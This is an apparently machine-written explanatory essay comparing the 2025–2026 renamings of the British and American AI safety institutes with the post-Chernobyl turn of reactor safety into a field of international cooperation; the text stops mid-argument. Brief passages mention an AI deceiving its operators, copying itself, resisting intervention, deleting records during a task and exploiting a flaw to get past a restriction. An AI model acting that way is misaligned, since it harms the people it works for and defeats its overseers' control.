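# The renaming of government AI safety institutes toward security, and the comparison with nuclear safety after Chernobyl

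## The institutes, their new names, and what "safety" and "security" mean

An AI safety institute is a small government body that tests the most capable AI models and studies the harm they could do. Britain and the United States founded theirs in November 2023, and a year later ten governments joined their institutes and offices into an international network. The institutes are not regulators and mostly rely on companies agreeing to have their models tested.

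In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American government turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 it changed that name too. Some observers see these changes as the reverse of what happened to nuclear power after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. Governments on both sides of the Cold War then came to treat reactor safety as a technical subject on which rivals could work together. Others think the new names have done little harm, or even that they protect the institutes' work.

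| Body | Name at founding | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (14 February 2025) |
| American institute | U.S. AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (3 June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| The network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

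### The founding of the institutes and the network

The British institute came first, by a few days. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee from Donelan, then technology secretary. The institute was to be a more permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, an existing government team. Sunak and Donelan launched it the following week at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first international summit on the subject.

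The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry to which the UK institute belongs, published its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023. DSIT gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold; doing basic research on safety; and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public on a voluntary basis. DSIT also said the institute would not decide regulation, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

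DSIT gave two reasons for a government to do this work. Most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests, especially those related to national security, also need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Security was therefore part of the case for the British institute from the start, and the founding paper states: "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

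The paper named four areas for early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could help a malicious person with cybercrime, chemistry, biology or large-scale disinformation
- societal impacts, among them psychological harm, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy
- the safety and security of the system itself, such as whether determined users can break its safeguards
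- loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system

The second and fourth of these matter for what came later, because the minister who renamed the institute dropped one and kept the other.

The AI Security Institute was small when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In an early account of its approach to evaluations, it reported having two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. By the time it published its *Fourth progress report*, before the Seoul summit of May 2024, its technical team had grown to more than 30 people. It had also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests.

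The American institute followed on 1 November 2023. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and has no tradition of enforcement. The department told the institute to develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing of AI models" and for marking AI-generated content, as well as test environments for researchers. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists combating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy among the institute's tasks. The department promised at the outset that the institute would work with its British counterpart.

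The two bodies then helped to build the wider International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched its *Mission Statement* (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They described themselves as technical organisations and chose four areas for joint work: sharing research, working towards common practices for testing (possibly through joint tests), agreeing on how to interpret the results, and bringing in countries at every level of development. The statement uses the word "safety" throughout and "security" once, in a list with inclusivity and trust.

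The United States was the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), and the opening meeting covered synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large models on which many products are built) and risk assessment. China was not a member. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted its absence because China had attended the Bletchley Park summit a year earlier. The renamings may have affected cooperation between rivals, but they did not cause this exclusion, since the network left out the main rival while every institute in it still described its work as safety.

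### Two words, and one word

Safety means protection against harm from accidents and faults and, for AI, from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Security means protection against deliberate hostile acts such as theft, sabotage, attack and misuse. In politics, security also means protection of the state, and much of the dispute over the new names arises because speakers easily switch between these two meanings of security.

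If a company asks an AI agent to tidy up its files and the agent deletes the customer records, that is a safety failure, because nobody meant harm. It is a security failure when a foreign intelligence service breaks into an AI company and copies a model, even if the model worked perfectly.

Many of the cases that worry governments most involve both safety and security. If a model finds a software flaw unprompted, in the middle of another task, and uses it to get past a restriction, that is a safety problem. If a thief asks the same model to find the same flaw in a bank's systems, that is a security problem. Both depend on whether the model can find the flaw, so one capability test serves for both. The security problem also requires testing whether safeguards hold against a determined person, while the safety problem requires testing what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything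 bad. An institute that lost interest in safety could keep all of its capability tests and most of its safeguard tests, but it would drop the study of tendencies.

DSIT made much the same distinction in 2023. Its discussion of dual-use capabilities referred to malicious actors who use AI as a tool. Its discussion of loss of control referred to avoiding "accidents" and listed an AI's abilities to deceive human operators, copy itself without help and adapt when people try to intervene.

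The distinction is partly an accident of English. Chinese uses *anquan* for both words, Russian uses *bezopasnost* and Spanish uses *seguridad*, so the usual Spanish translations of "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" are identical. Nuclear specialists solved this problem long ago with more specific terms. In Spanish, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, calls safety *seguridad tecnológica* and security *seguridad física*. For security, it adds "physical" before *bezopasnost* in Russian and uses a different compound, *anbao*, in Chinese. Speakers of these languages can therefore make the distinction when they need to. But a change of name that sounds like a change of side in London or Washington may hardly register in Beijing, and anyone who argues that the word itself sent a signal to China has to account for that.

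### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new British name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders. An AI summit in Paris had taken place a few days earlier. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications": the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

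Along with the new name, the government announced a criminal misuse team that would work jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The government named the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners too. It said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

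The change also had an economic aim, as the title of the release suggests. Kyle presented it as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", reasoning that people take up a technology they trust. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on the use of AI in public services.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expects of such a body. Other parts of the department would handle questions of bias, through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In a written statement to Parliament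 the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities it had always had.

In Munich, Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that its focus had been on security from the start. The press release that carried both remarks also called the announcement a "reset". The remit did become narrower than in the founding paper, where DSIT had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's first subjects. But Kyle's claim fits better with what the institute had actually been testing. Its April 2024 exercise on publicly available frontier models covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias. So the government probably dropped a promise that the institute had not done much to keep, which is a smaller change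 than the new name suggests.

The mention of free speech is odder, because DSIT had never given the institute a brief on it. The closest topic in the founding paper is disinformation. On the day of Kyle's announcement, at the same conference, the American vice-president, JD Vance, accused European governments of retreating from free speech. Kyle may have had Washington in mind, but he gave no such reason, and the only evidence for it here is the timing.

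Kyle kept a concern at least as important as what he dropped, that danger may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Both the letter and the statement cite the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for this warning. Kyle wrote that the country must not ignore such risks, and told Parliament that the renamed institute would be critical to dealing with them. This is safety work by the definitions above, but the British government continued it under the heading of security. In British official usage since 2025, "security" has therefore covered a good part of what "safety" used to mean.

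The intended audience for the institute's results shifted a little. In 2023 DSIT said that the institute would "make its work available to the world". In 2025 Kyle promised to share its research "with our allies" and spoke of "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". This wording identifies the institute with one group of countries, which the 2023 wording did not. The shift is still modest, because DSIT had always reserved the right to hold back findings that it could not share safely.

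### The United States, June 2025

The American change was less tidy. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025 that the government should offer people someone who could answer questions about a new model, including "Is this a safe model?", and immediately added that the government was not going to regulate it. Two days later, Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a plan that still had "safety" in the name. One of Axios's two sources had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the body kept largely the same responsibilities, including its international work.

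By 3 June, the U.S. institute no longer had "safety" in its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". He objected to security being used as a pretext for rules on American companies, but not to testing AI systems for security.

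The department gave CAISI six duties. It would be the industry's main point of contact in government and help companies write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and track international competition. It would search adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors (hidden ways in) and "malign foreign influence". It would coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Abroad, it would "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance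 of international AI standards.

The word "demonstrable" matters because a tester can demonstrate today that a model helps with a cyber-attack, while loss of control is largely a forecast. The department did not mention loss of control, and the nearest phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", concerns only adversaries' systems. "Such as" leaves the list open, so the statement does not forbid CAISI to study whether an American model deceives its operators, but the department did not ask for that work. A few months earlier, Kyle had made a point of keeping that subject in.

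Only the British name changed from "safety" to "security", though people often describe both renamings that way. Neither American name contains the word "security". The new American name refers to standards and innovation, but "security" appears throughout the institute's duties. Lutnick's statement uses "safety" only in the institute's old name.

### The United States, autumn 2026

The second American renaming began with President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" and had nothing to do with safety or security. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traced it to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the government's AI plan that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". In September 2026 he put several names to a vote on Truth Social, his social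 network, and on 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would from then on use "Super Intelligence", or SI.

A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs the executive branch to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and not to acknowledge the old one. The stated reason is that the new term better captures "the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology and the "limitless opportunities" it creates (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That reason does not mention danger, though Trump acknowledged on 4 December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that one had to be a little careful.

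The order changes very little in law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, pointed out that SI means whatever American law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it includes spam filters. Researchers and companies have long used "superintelligence" to mean a mind that surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, so a reader who doesn't know the legal definition could easily think the American institute now studies only such minds.

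Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old words in the meantime. The law firm Wiley Rein warned in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that federal terms might diverge from those in international industry standards, which would be awkward for an agency that works on standards. Agencies have complied unevenly. Giella found both terms side by side on pages of the State and Energy Departments.

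The American institute had its new name within two weeks. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and described it as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models "for safety and capabilities". The institute's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives no separate reason for the name, so this report relies on the president's reasons. The page repeats the six duties of June 2025 almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI" and a couple of references to a particular NIST laboratory replaced by "NIST staff". It still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI. The new name puts "Innovation" before "Standards", which may be meaningful or may only make a better acronym. On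 this evidence, the 2026 change reflects the president's vocabulary and reveals hardly anything about the institute's mandate, so the 2025 change is more useful to examine.

### Securitization and related terms

Critics and defenders of the renamings both draw on terms from international relations for how a subject moves into or out of the realm of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the main one, securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with standing, usually a political leader, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a nation, and claims that this justifies exceptional measures outside normal politics. They call this attempt a securitizing move. However dangerous the issue is, it is securitized only if the audience accepts the claim. Desecuritization returns an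 issue from emergency politics to ordinary bargaining, regulation or technical work. They generally preferred it because they regarded security as a failure to handle a matter by normal means.

By this standard the British renaming was a securitizing move at most. Kyle named a threat at a security conference, people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", but he asked for no exceptional powers. The results were a research team, some partnerships and a new name. Lutnick's statement is harder to classify. His complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security" is almost a textbook demand for desecuritization, at least for American companies, but in the duties on backdoors and foreign influence he treats adversaries' systems as a threat to the state.

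Olaf Corry added a third possibility in a 2012 article on climate politics, "Securitisation and 'Riskification'". Corry separated threats, which cause harm directly and call for defence against an enemy, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. To riskify an issue is to treat it as a risk and respond with long-term precaution, by making what one values less vulnerable and better governed, with no enemy to defeat. DSIT's 2023 plan fits this description well, because it gave the institute the purpose of "minimising surprise" and counted unexpected abilities in the models among its concerns. The criminal misuse team of 2025 fits it less well because it has adversaries.

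The last term is macrosecuritization, which Buzan and Wæver described in their 2009 article "Macrosecuritisation and security constellations" as securitization on a scale larger than the state, one that brings together many smaller security concerns and puts them in order. Their leading example was the Cold War, in which each bloc claimed to defend a way of life for all mankind, so the original concept includes conflicts that split the world in two. Only one variety matters for the argument about AI. Buzan and Wæver called it physical threat universalism, the claim that something, such as nuclear weapons or global warming, endangers all of humanity. Such a threat gives rival states a common interest. Donelan came close to this claim in the foreword to the British founding paper, which refers to a "shared challenge posed to all of humanity". Fifteen months later, in Munich, Kyle promised to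 protect a narrower group, Britain's citizens "and those of our allies".

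## How reactor safety became a field of cooperation after Chernobyl

Before 1986 the Soviet Union kept its reactor accidents secret, even from the people who ran its reactors. On 3 July 1986 Viktor Bryukhanov, director of the Chernobyl plant since 1970, told the Communist Party's ruling Politburo that he and his staff "did not know" about a similar accident near Leningrad in 1975. His words come from *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a transcript translated by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Both plants used the RBMK, a Soviet reactor design in which graphite sustains the chain reaction and water carries away the heat.

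Operators shut a reactor down by pushing control rods, which absorb neutrons, into its core. In 1983 engineers found that the rods at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania, could briefly speed up the reaction as they went in. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the fault and promised to correct it but changed nothing, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Apparently most people in the industry believed that the conditions that made the fault dangerous would never arise.

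The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 destroyed the reactor core. The Ministry of Energy first told the Politburo that the fire was out, that the core was cooling and that nobody needed to leave the nearby city, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). The CIA heard of the accident only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the official Soviet announcement, according to the collection's second volume (Savranskaya, 2020). In July Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was still asking his officials why the first news of the radioactive cloud had come from the Swedes. Nikolai Slyunkov, the party leader in Belarus, added that his republic had not received the measurements sent to Ukraine.

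Secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. Soviet officials put the number of dead at two, which was right for the first day, but American intelligence analysts called the figure "preposterous". The accident could easily have remained a subject for propaganda. Jack Matlock, on the staff of the US National Security Council, described the Soviet response as a "PR fiasco" and thought Washington could benefit from it indirectly, though he warned against cornering Gorbachev.

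Fallout had crossed so many borders that denying the accident was useless. The leaders of seven industrialised countries asked Moscow to explain the cause of the explosion, so that other countries could avoid a similar accident, and called for wider IAEA guidelines on sharing information. Gorbachev insisted on informing both the West and the socialist countries, some of which ran Soviet-supplied reactors. When Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, visited Moscow on 9 May, the Soviet government offered to provide information. On 21 May the agency's board decided to call a meeting of experts.

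### The Vienna meeting, August 1986

More than 500 experts from 62 countries attended the meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute, the leading Soviet centre for nuclear research, headed a delegation of 28 specialists, who brought a 382-page report.

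The Soviet experts described a test of whether a turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators started. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and the staff withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. They started the test anyway. As the pumps slowed, more of the cooling water turned to steam. In an RBMK at low power, more steam makes the reaction stronger, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water while the graphite keeps the reaction going. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means steam bubbles. The Soviet experts calculated that power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds.

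The visitors responded with hundreds of written questions. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the director general, called the presentation "frank and open". Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) described the Soviet report as "very frank". The Soviet government had been much less open four months earlier, when it announced the accident only after Sweden detected it.

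The Soviet account in Vienna was also incomplete. Legasov admitted several weaknesses in the reactor's design, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain* reported at the time, so the delegation did not blame only the operators. But it did not mention the fault in the control rods. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, had told the Politburo on 3 July that the rods could strengthen the reaction "in the initial period of their insertion". He had also passed on his experts' warning that an international inspection would leave the RBMK "ostracized". Soviet experts also said that 100 reactor-years of experience with RBMKs had produced no "precursor" to the accident, despite the earlier events at Leningrad in 1975 and Ignalina in 1983.

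The report may have left out other material. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson said in 1991 that officials, on Legasov's instructions, had removed about six pages on fallout over Belarus just before the meeting. His account comes second-hand, through the Kyiv Post, and is weaker evidence than the Politburo transcript.

The delegation did not explain why it left out the rods, but one plausible reason is that the country depended on these reactors. RBMKs produced about half of Soviet nuclear electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Managers could correct operators' carelessness with training and discipline, but a shutdown system that could set off an explosion was a reason to close every RBMK plant.

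### The two conventions of September 1986

Governments adopted two treaties, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance, at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency's General Conference on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. They could move quickly because the agency had issued non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and its staff had drawn up new schemes before the experts met. Gittus, a British delegate, noted in the report *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* that Hans Blix, the agency's director general, mentioned these schemes in his opening speech in August.

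The first treaty deals with warning other countries. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets out when the duty begins:

- The accident involves one of the facilities or activities on a list, which includes reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities and the transport of nuclear fuel.
- Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
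- The release has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The government concerned must then "forthwith notify" the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the states that the release may affect. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly report what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken. Each party also names a contact point that other governments can reach at any hour.

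The list covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading includes the reactor of a military submarine, but it does not include nuclear weapons. A government would have to give notice if a submarine's reactor leaked towards a neighbour's coast, but not if a warhead on the same submarine broke open. For accidents outside the list, the convention provides only that governments "may notify". The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) said they would voluntarily report weapon accidents too.

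The duty also depends on radiation crossing a border. The discovery at Ignalina in 1983 would not have triggered it, because no radiation escaped. The convention therefore helps neighbouring countries protect their people from fallout, but it does not oblige any country to share the kind of knowledge that might have prevented Chernobyl.

The second treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, lets a government ask any other party, or the IAEA, for help, whether or not the accident began on its own territory. The request must specify what the government needs. A government that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to refuse. Parties also tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could make available. The country that receives help normally directs the work on its own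 soil, which made the treaty easier to accept for governments that disliked the idea of foreign teams at their nuclear sites.

The notification convention came into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, because it needed the consent of only three states. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, and governments are still joining. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan as parties since 2025.

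In its summary report, INSAG asked the agency to go beyond warnings and emergency help by expanding its system for reporting smaller incidents, analysing the reports for lessons and offering more review missions, in which foreign specialists visit a plant at its government's invitation. "We need not learn from serious accidents alone," the group wrote. According to a UK government file, the agency sought about 15 new professional posts and another $2 million for this work, on top of a budget of $6 million. In 1989, plant operators set up their own channel, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

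### Safety culture and the revised causes

INSAG published its first account of the accident, INSAG-1, in September 1986. The group had about a week to write it and relied mainly on what the Soviet experts had said. It found the root cause in the "human element" and called for a "nuclear safety culture" at every plant. The group meant by this better training, internal and external audits, and staff who were always aware that any departure from procedure might be dangerous. It wanted one senior person at each plant to have complete authority over safety, and it expected managers to discipline those who broke the rules.

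This account also suited people outside the Soviet government. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error while stressing how different the RBMK was from their own reactors. INSAG concluded that nuclear power, with existing safety principles properly applied, remained "an acceptable and beneficial source of energy". Engineers on both sides wanted their industry to survive, and blaming a few operators threatened it less than blaming the design. The emphasis on operators probably made it easier to begin cooperating, but it also made the account of the accident less accurate.

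Outside analysts in several countries then used the data from Vienna to try to reproduce the power surge in computer models, which helped them find what the delegation had left out. Some found that the effect of the steam alone could not explain the surge, so they looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the control rods had contributed, and Soviet experts acknowledged the problem at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

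Most of the rods had graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When an operator withdrew a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started to move down again, the graphite pushed the water out of the lower end of the channel. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, the reaction there grew stronger before the absorbing part could reach it. A rod took 18 seconds to move all the way in. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and this fault a "positive scram".

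INSAG issued its revised account, INSAG-7, in 1992, after two Soviet commissions had reviewed the evidence. It changed its mind on several points:

| Subject | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it at the time |
| Switching off the emergency cooling system | A violation by the operators | The chief engineer could authorise it, and did; it did not affect the accident |
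| Blocking the automatic shutdown that follows when both turbines stop | A crucial violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
| Control rods | Too slow, with too many of them withdrawn | Also faulty in design; inserting them was probably a decisive factor |
| Main emphasis | Errors by the operators | Design faults and the Soviet safety system, along with serious errors by the operators |

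The first account went wrong on the 700-megawatt limit, for example, because INSAG relied on what Soviet experts told it in the week after the meeting. In July, Shcherbina had told the Politburo that such a limit was "now" in place, so the authorities seem to have introduced it after the accident. If so, the operators were blamed for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

INSAG called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the rods for so long without correcting them, and said its first account would have been different if the delegation had revealed the fault. It still criticized the operators, who had changed the test procedure on the spot when the reactor was already in an abnormal state and had left the rods where they could not have stopped a surge quickly even without the design fault. It also declined to retract INSAG-1 as a whole. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer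 in charge of the test, disputed parts of the new account too.

In 1986 INSAG applied the idea of safety culture mostly to the people who run a plant. INSAG-4, a fuller treatment published in 1991, traced a good safety culture back to national law, which decides who is responsible for what. By 1992 INSAG had found the culture deficient "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". The Soviet regulator had lacked independence and could not resist pressure to produce electricity. This was a much harsher criticism of the government than a complaint about careless staff, and INSAG published it after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

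### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The 1986 treaties covered the response to accidents, and in June 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in Vienna, which deals with preventing them. By then Western governments were worried about the Soviet-designed reactors still running in Russia, Ukraine, Lithuania and several countries in eastern Europe. The convention came into force in October 1996.

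The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, and the fuel and waste facilities on the same site that are directly related to running them. It excludes military reactors, ships, research reactors and separate fuel factories. Each party promises to have a legal framework for safety and a regulator with enough authority, money and staff, and to separate the regulator effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The licence holder has the main responsibility for safety. These duties correspond closely to the failings that INSAG described in 1992.

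The convention requires each government to review the safety of its older plants and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If a government cannot bring a plant up to standard, it should plan to close it as soon as practically possible. But it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when choosing the date, so a country that relied on an RBMK could keep it running for years without clearly breaching the convention. The preamble describes the convention as a commitment to fundamental principles rather than to detailed standards.

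Peer review is the main means of enforcement:

1. Before each review meeting, every party writes a national report on how it has carried out its duties.
2. The other parties read the report and send written questions.
3. The parties meet in Vienna, at intervals of no more than three years. Each presents its report to a group of other countries and answers their questions.
4. The full meeting considers the results of the groups and agrees on a public summary.

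Governments discuss their national reports in confidence. The convention provides for no plant inspections and no sanctions against governments that ignore advice. The agency describes it as an incentive instrument, meaning that it relies on the parties' common interest in safety and their wish to look competent to their peers. This is weaker than an inspection system, but it gave officials from rival states a regular reason to read and criticise each other's work.

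### How reactor safety left security politics

In the terms of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, this was desecuritization, but mainly in the Soviet Union and in exchanges between East and West. Soviet authorities had treated accidents as state secrets, and reactor safety now became a subject of ordinary technical work. In the West, regulators, courts and engineers had long handled reactor safety, so its status changed little.

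Governments made cooperation easier by separating civil reactors from weapons, although the two were closely linked in both physics and Soviet administration. The ministry responsible for designing the RBMK, under the cover name Medium Machine Building, also ran the Soviet weapons programme. Its minister, Yefim Slavsky, told the Politburo that the reaction in a reactor was the same as in a bomb, except that people controlled it. Gorbachev also connected the two, saying that one or two more such accidents would be worse than "a total nuclear war". The treaties did not adopt this language of a threat to survival. The 1986 notification convention left out weapons, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety left out all military reactors as well, so a government could answer questions about a power station without discussing its bombs.

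Most of the discussion was also between engineers and regulators. A Swiss nuclear scientist chaired the meeting in August 1986, Soviet specialists helped INSAG to clarify its report, and disagreements were about technical questions whose answers could be checked. The correction about the control rods came about this way, without one government accusing another of bad faith. But politicians had to permit the exchange first. Gorbachev decided that the Soviet Union would give an account in Vienna, and the omissions from that account suggest there were limits on what the experts could say.

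Safety was also separate from security, and had been since before Chernobyl. In 1979, governments adopted a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material, mainly to prevent theft during international transport. A plant that reports a faulty type of valve helps other plants replace theirs, but reporting a gap in its fence could help a thief. Engineers from rival countries could discuss valve failures in detail because nobody expected them to discuss plant security as well.

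The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines nuclear safety as maintaining proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from "undue radiation risks". It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve nuclear or other radioactive material, or related facilities and activities. The agency publishes a separate series of guidance on each. A third field, safeguards, covers the spread of nuclear weapons, and in it the agency's inspectors check that governments do not divert material to make bombs.

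The agency also says there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security. It says security concerns intentional acts, while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so a radioactive release caused by sabotage concerns both. The two also overlap in plant design, access control and emergency planning. For example, a locked door that keeps out a saboteur may also delay a worker who needs to reach a valve. Safety and security specialists therefore have to work together inside each plant, even though governments negotiate on the two in different places.

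### What governments did not agree to

The obligations were weak from the start. Under the notification convention, the country that has the accident first judges whether a release could matter to its neighbours, and the convention sets no numerical threshold and no procedure for checking that judgement. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of this when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025. The agency's review missions were voluntary.

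Cooperation also did not close the RBMK reactors. Shcherbina's commission proposed planning no new ones but finishing six already under construction. Soviet engineers changed the fuel, added absorbers to reduce the effect of steam and made the shutdown system faster. INSAG supported these changes in 1986 but said it could not confirm that they were sufficient. In 1992 it still attributed the improvements it listed to others, with the words "INSAG has been told".

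Information also moved more freely between experts than to the public. On 8 May 1986 the Soviet health ministry secretly raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold, according to protocols that the journalist and parliamentarian Alla Yaroshinskaya copied in 1991. In November 1988, more than two years after Legasov's presentation, the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev to complain that officials were obstructing a nuclear engineer's book about the accident. Sakharov thought it illogical that people abroad should know more about Chernobyl than Soviet citizens.

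## The view that the renamings reverse the path taken after Chernobyl

On this view, governments after 1986 moved reactor safety out of secrecy and rivalry, and since 2025 they have been moving AI safety the other way. The argument at its strongest has four premises:

1. Rival governments cooperate more easily when they treat a danger as a technical risk they share.
2. Under their new names and mandates, the British and American institutes treat AI as a matter of national security and national advantage.
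3. An institute that works this way studies different harms and shares its findings with fewer people.
4. Cooperation on AI safety therefore narrows to allies, or stops.

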